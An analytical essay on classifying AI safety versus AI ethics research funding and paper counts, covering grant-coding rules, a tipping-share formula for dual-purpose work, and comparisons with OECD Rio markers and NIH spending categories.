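Companies don't publish their internal safety spending as grants, so one estimate was made by multiplying the likely number of people on their safety teams by a typical salary and roughly doubling the result to cover other costs. For four companies this came to $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. The estimate for Anthropic assumed a team of 10 to 40 people. An employee who tests models for both bias and hacking ability may or may not be counted, depending on her team.

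The range for universities was far wider, from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low figure includes only academics connected with effective altruism, while the high one adds contributions from other academics. Universities do a lot of research on robustness and transparency, so most of the gap probably reflects disagreement about how much dual-purpose work to count. The author chose about $1 million as a cautious estimate, then added $10 million for a US government programme in 2023. The total therefore excludes almost all the dual-purpose work at universities.

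The January 2025 update put funding for 2024 at $111.2 million, of which $63.6 million came from Open Philanthropy. It listed no spending by companies on their own safety teams. It also included no comparable total for present-harm work, so it can't show which agenda had more money.

### Who received it

Sorting grants by recipient works well for small organisations with one purpose but badly for universities, where the same department may employ both a fairness researcher and somebody studying AI takeover.

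General support grants are also hard to classify because recipients may spend them as they like. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) notes that Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. This general support grant made up about 70% of the $43.2 million that one dataset records as Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending that year. OpenAI did safety research, but it was also building more capable AI. Counting the whole grant as catastrophic-risk funding assumes that none of it paid for the capabilities work.

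Yearly totals also depend on when a large grant is counted. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches the safety of advanced AI, announced commitments that five main supporters made during 2025. Most of the money came from one three-year grant of $28,675,000, or about $9.6 million a year, listed in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Counting the grant when the funder commits it puts the full amount in 2025, while counting it as it is spent puts most of it in later years.

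Counting grants in the year they are committed can distort comparisons between the agendas. Suppose two foundations each spend $10 million a year, but one renews its grants annually while the other commits three years of funding at once. In the year of the commitment, the second appears to give three times as much as the first, and for the next two years it appears to give nothing.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The post mentions more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist oversight, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These two commitments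 total about $138 million, but only about $58 million a year if the money is spread evenly. Coefficient Giving's funding is surely growing, but commitments probably make it look like it is growing faster than what researchers spend.

Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals would also count some dollars twice, since FAR.AI's $30 million includes money from Coefficient Giving. The January 2025 overview avoided one such double count by removing Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that regrants the money to researchers.

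### Which programme it came from

Programme names are convenient for sorting grants because they show which budget a foundation used, but one name can cover a wide range of work. Open Philanthropy's grants for potential risks from advanced AI included $100,000 for the AI Incident Database, which it describes as a collection of incidents in which AI systems "have caused real-world harm". That description fits the present-harm agenda, even though the focus area suggests catastrophic risk.

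A grant can also fall under two programmes. Open Philanthropy (2022) filed $2,869,940 for a technology policy fellowship under both biosecurity and advanced AI. Adding the focus-area totals together would count the fellowship twice. Counting it once means deciding how much of it was about AI, but the public entry gives only a combined amount.

Names also change. In 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A search for programmes with "safety" in their names would have found both institutes in 2024 and neither a year later.

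The word "safety" can be misleading in funding totals. The US National Science Foundation's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, planned to award $20 million over two years. Of this, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy, which filed its share under potential risks from advanced AI. The January 2025 overview counted the programme as AI safety.

The call itself is broader. NSF mentioned systems used in healthcare, criminal justice and finance, and asked for research on keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. It also listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a failure to prevent, which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. NSF excluded proposals that make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate, an attempt to screen out the ordinary capability research that Ren and colleagues warned about.

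NSF spent $10.9 million on the first 11 projects. Several concern self-driving cars, robots or power systems. One, at Harvard, is about the safety of generative AI in the "near and long term". Another, at two universities in California and Illinois, aims both to prevent discrimination and to align AI with human values. Neither "catastrophic-risk research" nor "present-harm research" fits all 11 well.

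Based on the programme's synopsis, the overview includes adversarial robustness among the programme's subjects, but the full call excludes research on defending systems against adversaries. Such mistakes are easy to make when classifying grants from summaries, and for most grants a summary is the only description available.

### What the entry says it is for

Stated purpose is the most informative of the four rules when the funder gives enough detail, but funders describe similar work differently. Besides his Open Philanthropy grant, Bau has $9 million from NSF to lead the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers access to the internal workings of large language models. In its announcement, NSF emphasises AI's effects on society, transparency and accountability, and says the project will work with public interest technology groups. The research areas overlap heavily, but Open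 Philanthropy's grant looks like catastrophic-risk work and NSF's more like present-harm work.

A grant's results can also differ from its stated purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) describes a $116,072 grant, again filed under advanced AI, for Sam Marks's postdoctoral position in Bau's lab. The following year, Marks and colleagues published the method that removed most of the gender bias from a job classifier. If the grant paid for any of that research, money from a catastrophic-risk budget helped produce a tool against discrimination.

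Sorting by purpose is still the only rule that can show what kinds of research a funder supports. Tom Barnes used it to sort Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants for 2024, which he counted at $28 million. About $19 million of that (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarking, which are often dual-purpose. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $739,866 for a software engineering benchmark. Such a benchmark could give early warning that models are becoming able to do AI research on their own, but developers could also use it to make models better at programming. Open Philanthropy also gave Professor Daniel Kang $680,000 to study AI benchmarks.

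Barnes's total is now mostly of historical interest. The table compares it with three other totals for the same funder in the same year.

| Total for 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $28 million | Technical AI safety grants, in Barnes's count |
| About $50 million | Technical AI safety, in an earlier figure from Open Philanthropy |
| $63.6 million | AI safety grants, in the January 2025 overview |
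| $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding commitments, in Coefficient Giving's 2026 account |

The largest total is six times the smallest. Much of the difference is probably due to scope, since fieldbuilding can be expensive and Barnes counted only technical research. Some grants also reach the public database late or not at all. But no single definition explains all four figures. Coefficient Giving's own figures show that funding roughly doubled in a year, whereas comparing Barnes's $28 million with the $351 million for 2025 would suggest that it rose more than twelvefold.

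The 2026 account doesn't divide the money by research topic, so it can't show whether evaluations still receive the largest share. Its biggest example is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Alignment may well have overtaken evaluations, but a few large examples don't establish that.

### Interpretability money and attention

A dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, released in July 2026, combines topic labels with funding amounts. It includes 79 entries for grants worth $763.6 million in total and compares the money for each topic with the number of preprints about it. Interpretability stood out most, with about 37 times as many papers as its $1.04 million in grants would predict.

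The calculation divides the number of papers on a topic by the number expected from its funding:

gap = papers on the topic / (average papers per grant dollar × grant dollars for the topic)

A gap of 1 means a topic has the average number of papers for its funding. Because grant dollars are in the denominator, missing half of a topic's funding doubles its gap.

The dataset is missing far more than half of the funding for interpretability. Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2,642,273 over four years, which alone is more than twice the dataset's total for interpretability. It also gave Harvard $1 million to study whether language models form internal models of their users and themselves, and gave a group led by Atticus Geiger $737,000, partly for course materials and a mentorship programme. Bau had also received $562,128 from Open Philanthropy before the 2024 grant.

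With that 2024 grant and the one for Marks's position, these six grants come to about $6.15 million. Using that figure instead of $1.04 million reduces the gap from a factor of 37 to about 6. Adding NSF's $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric reduces it to about 2.5. There are probably more interpretability grants, which would reduce it further.

Some of the missing money may be in the dataset under another heading, because $83.6 million had no specific topic. More of it is probably absent. The dataset's 79 entries cover two decades, whereas the bulletin lists 226 public grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone. Some entries are whole budgets rather than individual grants. For instance, about two thirds of the nearly $97 million listed under evaluations is for government AI institutes in Canada, Australia and the EU. The dataset's only evaluation grant from Open Philanthropy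 is for $1.5 million, but Barnes found about $19 million in one year.

The calculation also omits venture capital. The dataset keeps investments separate from grants because investors expect a return, which is reasonable, but this excludes $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire. The salaries of interpretability researchers at Anthropic and other AI companies aren't counted either.

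The number of papers is just as sensitive to definitions. The author originally used "interpretability" as a search term on its own, but it matched so many general machine learning papers that dropping it reduced the count severalfold. Interpretability may still produce more papers per grant dollar than most topics, perhaps because many of its experiments are cheap. The dataset doesn't show that interpretability is underfunded.

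### Should the funder decide?

Some critics think sorting by funder is the right way to classify grants, not just a shortcut for people who can't find out what the money paid for. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, and separately Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, argue that funding networks shape which problems count as important. On this view, a grant for interpretability research not only produces a method but also trains students, creates jobs and gives one group of people more say over what the field does next.

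Coefficient Giving's own account supports part of this argument. Its staff write that when they think an organisation is missing from the field, "we consider it part of our jobs to help create it". Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, they approved $10 million for him to start an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A grant that large can change what researchers work on.

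The NSF programme shows that a funder's influence can extend beyond its own grants. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the $20 million, and according to the call for proposals, the programme builds on its funders' joint goals. But NSF also funded university researchers' proposals on power systems and self-driving cars, so Open Philanthropy's interest in advanced AI didn't turn the whole programme into research on catastrophic risk.

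The policy fellowship has drawn more direct criticism. After the 2022 cohort, it became the main programme of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical expertise in US government offices and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Remco Zwetsloot, the institute's director, about the concern that Open Philanthropy's focus on long-term risks might bias fellows against working on current harms. Zwetsloot replied that the funder had been "really hands-off" and that fellows and their hosts choose what to work on. Their subjects have included auditing AI tools for equity, and one fellow helped run a government programme for free COVID tests and masks.

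Zwetsloot has an obvious interest in saying so, and whoever selects the fellows can affect policy without giving them instructions. Still, the 2022 hosts were varied. They included the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on catastrophic risks, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil rights online. If a fellow at the Center spent a year on discriminatory hiring software, you could infer very little about the work from the grant's origin.

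The conference tracker allows a broader test, because its creators also searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve, 150 (about 16%) named a tracked organisation or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019.

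Those connections therefore give no basis for classifying 84% of the 2026 papers. The true share with connections is somewhat higher than 16%, because the search covered only a chosen list of organisations and the creators estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations. But the tracked organisations include AI companies, so a smaller share has a philanthropic funder. Across all years, 120 of about 2,300 papers name Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements.

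The fall in the share of papers with a tracked funder is strong evidence against using the funder to classify safety research in general, but weaker evidence against the critics' claim about influence. If early grants made a topic fashionable, later researchers could take it up with money from elsewhere, and the share would fall. It would also fall if researchers became interested in safety for their own reasons after ChatGPT came out, and the acknowledgements don't show which explanation is right.

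The critics and their opponents are partly answering different questions. Sorting grants by funder helps show who has power over research priorities, since a foundation can stop paying for work it no longer likes. Estimating how much research could reduce discrimination requires looking at what the money paid for, whatever the donor hoped to achieve.

### Eight grants under four rules

The table applies each rule to grants described above, with the two funders' shares of the NSF programme on separate lines. "Neither" means the rule gives no reason to choose an agenda. The entries for stated purpose disregard the name of the focus area, since the programme column already covers it.

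| Grant | Funder | Recipient | Programme | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, Open Philanthropy's $5 million | Catastrophic-risk | Neither | Catastrophic-risk | Both |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF's $15 million | Neither | Neither | Neither | Both |
| AI Incident Database, $100,000 | Catastrophic-risk | Present-harm | Catastrophic-risk | Present-harm |
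| Berkeley software engineering benchmark, $739,866 | Catastrophic-risk | Neither | Catastrophic-risk | Neither |
| Bau's interpretability research, Open Philanthropy's $1,095,017 | Catastrophic-risk | Neither | Catastrophic-risk | Neither |
| Bau's interpretability platform, NSF's $9 million | Neither | Neither | Neither | Mostly present-harm |
| Technology policy fellowship, $2,869,940 | Catastrophic-risk | Both | Catastrophic-risk | Neither |
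| FAR.AI expansion, $28,675,000 | Catastrophic-risk | Catastrophic-risk | Catastrophic-risk | Catastrophic-risk |

Some of these decisions are debatable. The word "Safe" in the NSF programme's name could suggest catastrophic-risk work, and the January 2025 overview treated it that way. The fellowship was meant to train people for AI or biosecurity policy, and another coder might reasonably call it catastrophic-risk work because it included biosecurity.

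Only the FAR.AI grant gets the same label under every rule. Even that label describes the organisation better than its research, which includes dual-purpose work on robustness.

The funder and programme columns are identical because Open Philanthropy filed all six of its grants under advanced AI. Sorting by programme would be more useful for a foundation with separate programmes for civil rights and extinction risks.

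Six of the eight lines count as catastrophic-risk work under the funder rule, but only one does under the recipient rule or the stated-purpose rule. Most of the others move to "neither" or "both", and a count with only two classes would have to force them into one or the other. The two lines for the NSF programme differ only in who gave the money. NSF combined the money before choosing the projects, so nobody could say which funder's dollars paid for the work on self-driving cars.

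The AI Incident Database is the only grant whose classification switches completely from one agenda to the other. Its classification could soon change again, even if its editors' work stays the same. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, writes that philanthropy is poorly suited to maintaining the database, and is looking for sponsors among companies that sell AI governance and compliance services. If these companies take over the funding, the database will no longer count as catastrophic-risk work under the funder rule. Sponsors will also get "direct input" into its development, so a commercial funder could have more influence over the database than its label suggests.

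## When the coding choice changes which side is ahead

Moving the AI Incident Database's grant from one agenda to the other shifts only $100,000, far too little to change which agenda has the larger total budget. Evaluations and interpretability are much larger, and moving either could change which side is ahead. That depends on how much shared work there is and how large the gap between the two sides is without it.

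### The tipping share

Let P be the amount of present-harm work, C the amount of catastrophic-risk work and D the amount of dual-purpose work, all in the same unit, such as papers or dollars. Let s be the share of D that coders credit to the catastrophic-risk side. The rest goes to the present-harm side, so the totals are:

present-harm total = P + (1 − s)D

catastrophic-risk total = C + sD

Setting the two totals equal and solving for s gives the tipping share, s*, at which the sides tie:

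s* = (P − C + D) / 2D

The catastrophic-risk side leads if coders credit it with more than the threshold share s* of the shared work, and the present-harm side leads if they credit the catastrophic-risk side with less.

Suppose a count finds 300 present-harm papers, 200 catastrophic-risk papers and 400 dual-purpose papers. The tipping share is 500/800, or 0.625. If that share of the dual-purpose papers is assigned to the catastrophic-risk side, it gains 250 papers and the present-harm side gains the other 150, so each side has 450.

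If there are only 80 dual-purpose papers, the formula gives 180/160, or 1.125, which is more than all of the shared work. Even if all 80 go to the catastrophic-risk side, it has 280 papers and still trails. In general, the assignment of shared work can change the leader only if D is larger than the gap between P and C.

The tipping share is useful because nobody has to know the true value of s. If the tipping share is 62.5%, someone who credits 70% of the shared papers to catastrophic risk and someone who credits 90% will agree on which side is ahead.

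Some counting rules don't require choosing s, and these never change which side is ahead. If coders leave out the shared work, they compare P with C. If they double-count it, adding each shared item in full to both sides, they compare P + D with C + D. The gap is the same in both cases, and also when coders split the shared work equally.

The ratio between the two sides does depend on how coders treat shared papers. In the example with 400 shared papers, the present-harm side has 1.5 times as many papers as the other side if coders leave out the shared work (300 to 200), but only 1.17 times as many if they double count it (700 to 600). Adding the same number to both sides always moves the ratio closer to one. Someone who wants the gap to look large would therefore prefer to leave out shared work rather than double count it.

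Moving a paper from one side to the other changes the gap by two, because one side loses a paper and the other gains it. Dropping a paper changes the gap by only one.

The tipping shares and all the recombined totals in the following examples are new calculations from the researchers' published figures.

### Papers or people

Roytburg and Miller's counts give three different tipping shares if we use their "mixed" class as a rough stand-in for dual-purpose work, and ethics and safety for the two agendas.

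| What Roytburg and Miller counted | Ethics (P) | Safety (C) | Mixed (D) | Tipping share (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,959 | 2,874 | 609 | 0.57 |
| Authors | 7,264 | 9,634 | 3,792 | 0.19 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,003 | 1,233 | 2,328 | 0.45 |

Ethics leads safety by 85 papers before the 609 mixed papers are assigned to either side. Safety takes the lead only if it gets at least 348 of them. When authors are counted instead, safety leads by 2,370 before the mixed authors are assigned, and it stays ahead unless it gets less than 19% of them.

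An equal split of the mixed work therefore puts ethics ahead by papers and safety ahead by authors, as does any other share between 0.19 and 0.57. Two people who agree on how to divide the mixed work could still disagree about which side is ahead if one counts papers and the other counts authors.

Safety could have more authors because its papers have longer author lists, or because more of its authors wrote only one paper. Neither would necessarily mean that safety received more effort, because a person who spent three years on fairness and a person who helped with one robustness experiment each count once.

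Whether coders leave out mixed authors or count them on both sides matters most among authors with at least two papers, because more than half of them are mixed. Safety has 23% more people than ethics if coders leave out the mixed authors, but only 7% more if they count them on both sides.

The 85-paper lead for ethics is also fragile because Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, whose official proceedings weren't yet available. Silva and Oduro found many more safety papers than ethics papers at general conferences like these that year. Including the missing proceedings could easily have put safety ahead, even with every label unchanged. Roytburg and Miller also warn that a different taxonomy could give different results.

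### A lead of 69 papers

Silva and Oduro found 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers in 2025. Of the safety papers, 417 (about 32.5%) were in a group called "Interpretability & Understanding", which is nearly all interpretability research, with a little on monitoring models.

Treating those 417 papers as dual-purpose leaves 865 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers, so ethics leads by 348. If the 417 are instead divided between the two sides, the totals are equal when safety's share of them is (1,213 − 865 + 417) / 834, or about 0.92. Safety therefore leads only if it gets at least 383 of the 417, and assigning 35 to ethics would reverse the published result.

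Whether giving safety a 92% share is reasonable depends on whether the coder classifies papers by stated aim or by likely effect. Safety might well get that share by stated aim, since Silva and Oduro found that only 2% of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people or social groups. If the coder gives ethics only that 2%, safety stays ahead. The share is much harder to defend by likely effect, because the coder would have to believe that interpretability research is at least eleven times as useful against catastrophic risks as against present harms. Someone who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous might believe that, but the published demonstrations don't establish it.

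The stated-aim test could also put ethics ahead of safety without moving any interpretability paper from one side to the other. Across the six years of the study, 37% of safety abstracts didn't describe any harm. If a paper had to describe a harm to count, and the six-year rates held in 2025, safety would have about 810 papers. Ethics would have at least 940, because about 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people.

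The choice of conferences also affects the tipping share. At the seven general ones, safety led by 1,255 papers to 836. If all 417 interpretability and monitoring papers appeared there, as nearly all safety papers did, removing them from safety's count leaves it ahead by only 838 to 836, and the tipping share would fall from 0.92 to about 0.5. Someone who assigns three quarters of these papers to safety would then find ethics ahead across all ten conferences but safety ahead at the seven general ones.

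A lead of 69 papers is also small compared with the likely coding errors. It would vanish if the safety total were 5.4% too high. Silva and Oduro's main model and a second model disagreed on 15% of candidates at the motivation gate, where papers that treated safety or ethics as a side note were dropped. The human reviewer sided with the second model in 5 of the 34 disagreements in the sample. Those rates suggest that the main model got about 2% of its decisions wrong, or about 70 of the roughly 3,200 candidates in 2025, a total estimated from the usual pass rate.

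This estimate is very rough because it rests on only 34 disagreements, which would fit anywhere from about 30 to 145 mistakes, not counting any that both models made. Many of the mistakes would cancel out, since some would have raised the ethics total and others the safety total.

The 18 errors that the reviewer found in the first round of classification don't clearly favour either side. In each one, the model had kept a paper it should have dropped. Some of these papers were about "bias" in the statistical sense, which probably added to the ethics count, and others were about the security of narrow models, which probably added to the safety count. The fairest reading is that the two fields were about level in 2025. Silva and Oduro say that safety "overtook" ethics, which is true of their totals but more definite than the labels justify.

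### Which side a paper is on, and whether it counts

The formula assumes that all studies count the same papers, but codebooks also differ in which papers they include. Two studies can therefore disagree because they put a paper on different sides (a side change) or because one of them leaves it out (an inclusion change).

Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers with Roytburg and Miller's collection, so the two codings can be compared on the same papers. Roytburg and Miller's categories put 2,226 under safety, including explainability, and 2,091 under ethics. Safety leads here, although ethics led among the unmixed papers in the full collection, because the matched set has no mixed class and omits some of the collection's papers. Silva and Oduro's first round put about 678 of the same papers under safety and 1,940 under ethics, with the rest on neither side.

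The changes between the two classifications were:

- About 244 papers moved from safety to ethics, and 98 moved from ethics to safety.
- About 1,403 safety papers and 295 ethics papers dropped out of the comparison.

The next table applies these changes separately and then together. The totals could be off by a few papers because they come from rounded percentages.

| Recalculated comparison | Safety | Ethics | Leader |
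|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller's categories | 2,226 | 2,091 | Safety, by 135 |
| Side changes only | 2,081 | 2,236 | Ethics, by 155 |
| Inclusion changes only | 823 | 1,796 | Ethics, by 973 |
| Both, as in Silva and Oduro's first round | 678 | 1,940 | Ethics, by 1,262 |
| Both, but with reliability added to safety | 1,509 | 1,940 | Ethics, by 431 |
| Both, but with reliability and general machine learning added to safety | 2,376 | 1,940 | Safety, by 436 |

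Either kind of change alone would have put ethics ahead, but the inclusion changes were much larger. The gap moved by about 1,400 papers in favour of ethics, and inclusion changes account for roughly 1,100 of those.

Safety would not regain its lead even if it got back all the research on robustness and explanation that Silva and Oduro put under reliability. Ethics leads by 1,262 papers when the reliability papers are left out, and there are only about 830 reliability papers to divide. The tipping share is therefore about 1.26, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1.

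Safety leads only if about half of the 867 papers in the general machine learning class are also counted as safety. Its lead in Roytburg and Miller's categories therefore depends partly on papers that another classifier did not label as safety, ethics or even reliability. That classifier may have wrongly excluded some papers, but safety would regain the lead only if it had wrongly excluded hundreds.

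Most of the difference between these two studies comes from how much general research on reliable machine learning they count at all, which makes this the more useful question to debate. Whether interpretability belongs to safety or ethics affects only which side a paper is counted on, and even a perfectly fair division of the shared papers would leave most of the disagreement in place.

### Moving evaluations in the funding totals

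Dollars work the same way. One count of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants for 2024 came to $28 million, including about $19 million for evaluations. If all the evaluation money is dual-purpose, C is $9 million and D is $19 million. The count has no present-harm total, so the tipping share depends on what P turns out to be. With amounts in millions of dollars:

s* = (P − 9 + 19) / (2 × 19) = (P + 10) / 38

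The European AI & Society Fund, a present-harm funder, reported €3.5 million (about $3.8 million) in new grants for the same year in *Our impact in 2024*. Comparing only this fund with Open Philanthropy gives a tipping share of 0.36, so Open Philanthropy stays ahead even if 60% of the credit for evaluations goes to the present-harm side, but falls behind if all of it does.

The present-harm agenda includes more than a single European fund. If its true total were $20 million, the tipping share would be 0.79. At $28 million the tipping share would reach 1, and above that the present-harm side would lead no matter how coders classified evaluations.

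The same evaluation grants matter much less in Open Philanthropy's broader total of $168 million for 2024, which includes security and fieldbuilding. If $19 million of that was for evaluations, C rises to $149 million. The coding of the evaluation grants could then change which side is ahead only if present-harm funding was between $130 million and $168 million. The broader total may well contain more than $19 million in evaluation grants, which would widen that range.

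Pledges are harder to use because they don't belong to a single year. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* announced more than $200 million from a group of foundations to mitigate AI harms and promote responsible use, without a timetable. One overview put AI safety funding for 2024 at $111.2 million. The pledge is larger than that if the foundations spend it in one year, but the annual amount is slightly smaller if they spread it over two years and much smaller over five. The assumed spending period can therefore change which side is ahead even if the classification stays the same.

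Larger sums are now available on both sides. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year pledge by ten foundations, which comes to $100 million a year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists giving for 2025 that adds up to about $550 million, with some double counting between funders. Most of it came from Coefficient Giving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed $60 million.

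To make those two figures equal, coders would have to move about $225 million from the catastrophic-risk side to the present-harm side. That is nearly two thirds of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Evaluations received about two thirds of the money in the 2024 count, which covered a much narrower category. Even if evaluations made up the same share of the broader 2025 category, coders would have to credit almost all of that share to present harms to close the gap. Moving evaluations is therefore very unlikely to change which side is ahead in this comparison.

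The figure of $100 million a year for present harms is also generous. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) shows that by May 2026 the coalition's pooled fund had awarded $8 million to its first grantees and set aside another $10 million for an open call, though members may also be making grants directly. The coalition also supports the arts, education and human creativity, so a coder who counts only work aimed at reducing harm would leave out some of its funding, an inclusion change on the present-harm side.

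These funders are private, but governments also pay for a lot of shared research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates how much of the AI money from NSF's computer science directorate went to four topics between 2018 and 2022. Researchers sorted a random sample of grants by primary research direction, and by secondary ones where a grant had several. By primary direction, robustness and safety received about 6% of the AI money, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy's share grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022.

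If fairness and privacy are present-harm work, and robustness and interpretability are dual-purpose, then D is about 8% of the AI money. None of the four topics is specifically about catastrophic risk, so C is zero. With P as a percentage of the AI money, the formula becomes:

s* = (P + 8) / 16

In 2018, when privacy received almost nothing, P was a little over 2% and the tipping share was about 0.63. By 2022, P was over 8% and the tipping share was just above 1, so present-harm work would lead even if coders credited all the robustness and interpretability money to catastrophic risk. Growth in privacy research had made it less important how coders assigned the shared work, even though the shared work hadn't shrunk.

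The 2022 result is very close to the limit and rests on little data. The Federation of American Scientists sampled 100 grants a year, some of which were not about AI. Its summary also puts the latest privacy figure at about 5% instead of over 6%, which would make the tipping share 0.94. Still, crediting 94% of this research to catastrophic risk would be hard to justify, since the category includes ordinary work on making vision systems reliable.

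Counting secondary aims also changes how much work is in the comparison. The four topics received roughly 10–15% of the AI money each year by primary direction, but projects with at least a partial focus on them received about 18%. A project that mainly aims to improve performance but also aims to make a model easier to interpret counts only under the broader rule. It would add to D, so the way shared work is assigned could more easily decide which side is ahead.

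### A lead that shared work can't change

Silva and Oduro's totals for 2020 to 2025 are much further apart than their totals for 2025 alone. Over the full period, they count 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The gap was already there by the end of 2024, when ethics led by 3,013 papers to 900.

Counting interpretability papers as shared can't close safety's gap with ethics, because almost all of them are already coded as safety. The safety total can grow only if papers now coded as ethics also count toward it. The best candidates are the ethics papers on governance and law (183), auditing (178), and accountability and transparency (194), since much of that research could also help people oversee very powerful models.

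If a coder treats all 555 of those papers as dual-purpose, along with the 779 on interpretability and monitoring, the two sides share 1,334 papers. That leaves 3,671 papers only in ethics and 1,403 only in safety. Even if safety gets every shared paper, ethics still leads by 3,671 to 2,737, so no assignment of the shared papers can change which side is ahead.

The result would reverse only if the coder also treated the 976 papers on privacy and surveillance as shared and credited more than 78% of all shared work to safety. Most privacy research is about protecting personal data, so it would be strange to credit most of it to catastrophic risk, though some might help protect an advanced model from theft or misuse.

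A broader definition of safety could still put safety ahead of ethics. Silva and Oduro point out that readers who prefer a broader definition can add the reliability class to the safety total. Safety would need 2,045 more papers to take the lead, about 3% of the collection, and reliability could plausibly supply that many. Someone who claims that ethics led over these six years therefore doesn't need to defend a particular way of dividing interpretability, but does need to defend leaving research on the robustness of narrow models out of safety.

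## Ways of counting work that serves both sides

Other fields have had to count work that serves more than one purpose for much longer. A project that replants a mangrove forest can store carbon, shelter a coast from storms and protect rare species, so an aid donor has to decide whether to report it as climate spending, biodiversity spending or both. Medical research funders face the same choice with a study of depression in people with diabetes. The official rules in these fields differ a lot, and all of them have weaknesses that would carry over if people used them to count AI research.

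An invented grant makes the rules easier to compare. A foundation gives $1 million to a team that tests language models. In its application, the team says it mainly wants to find out whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon, but will also check whether the models score women's job applications lower than men's. The weapons tests cost $300,000 and the bias tests $100,000. The other $600,000 is a joint cost, which the team would have to pay even if it ran only one set of tests.

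### Scoring each objective separately

More than 150 governments, development banks and other donors report their projects to an OECD database and score them against a list of policy objectives. The Rio markers are the scores for four of these objectives: protecting biodiversity, combating desertification, limiting greenhouse gases and adapting to climate change. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for donors, defines the scores as follows:

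- 2 (principal): the donor would not have funded the project without this objective.
- 1 (significant): the project documents state the objective, and the donor adjusted the project to help meet it, but had other main reasons for funding it.
- 0 (not targeted): someone examined the project and found that it didn't target the objective in any significant way.
- Blank: nobody has assessed the project.

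Counts of AI research usually don't distinguish between papers judged not to serve a second agenda and papers never checked for it. If a coder puts a robustness paper under safety, for example, the totals don't show whether anyone considered its use against discrimination and ruled it out, or never considered it.

A project can score on several markers and can get a 2 on more than one. To calculate total climate aid, the OECD adds the money marked for adaptation to the money marked for limiting emissions, then subtracts the money marked for both. The invented grant would get a 2 for catastrophic risk and a 1 for present harm. It would add $1 million to each agenda's total, but subtracting the $1 million overlap means the combined total would rise by $1 million.

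The scores don't show how much of a budget serves each objective. The OECD calls them descriptive rather than quantitative, but funders still want totals, and the European Commission's *Scoring of the Rio markers and the policy markers* notes that the Commission also uses them to calculate financial contributions. Suppose a foundation counted a grant in full where an objective was principal and at 40% where it was significant. The invented $1 million grant would add $1 million to catastrophic-risk work and $400,000 to present-harm work. The two figures total $400,000 more than the grant itself, even though the discount makes the second look cautious.

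Markers depend on what the donor wrote before the project began. The OECD gives the example of a project that helps a health system cope with more water-borne and insect-borne disease. The donor can mark the project as adaptation only if the project documents mention that climate change is making these diseases more common, even though patients might get identical care either way. Interpretability research would have the same problem, because adding a sentence about loan applicants to a proposal could change the project's score without changing the experiments.

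Donors also score their own projects and may want to look generous. Axel and Katharina Michaelowa (2011) and Romain Weikmans and colleagues (2017) re-coded projects that donors had marked as climate-related and found over-reporting. An AI foundation that critics accuse of ignoring present harms would have a similar reason to give its evaluation grants a 1 for discrimination.

The OECD tries to limit this with rules for borderline cases. A project that only complies with environmental law is likely to get a 0, and so is a school retrofit that incidentally adds plants to the roof. A comparable AI rule might give a 0 to a developer that runs a standard bias test only because every other developer does. An earlier OECD proposal added a table of advice for each sector to reduce "the room for interpretation". The OECD also sends projects back to donors for revision if their titles and descriptions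 show no clear link to the environment. Checks like these can catch a description that omits the objective, but a donor could still pass them by mentioning it insincerely.

### Counting a project in full wherever it fits

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) counts each project at its full cost in every category it fits, rather than scoring or dividing projects. *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) gives NIH's spending in 332 overlapping categories. In NIH's hypothetical example, a project called "Depression in older men with diabetes" counts under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. If it cost $1 million, it would add $4 million to the total across categories. Other projects fit no category and add nothing, so the total doesn't equal NIH's budget.

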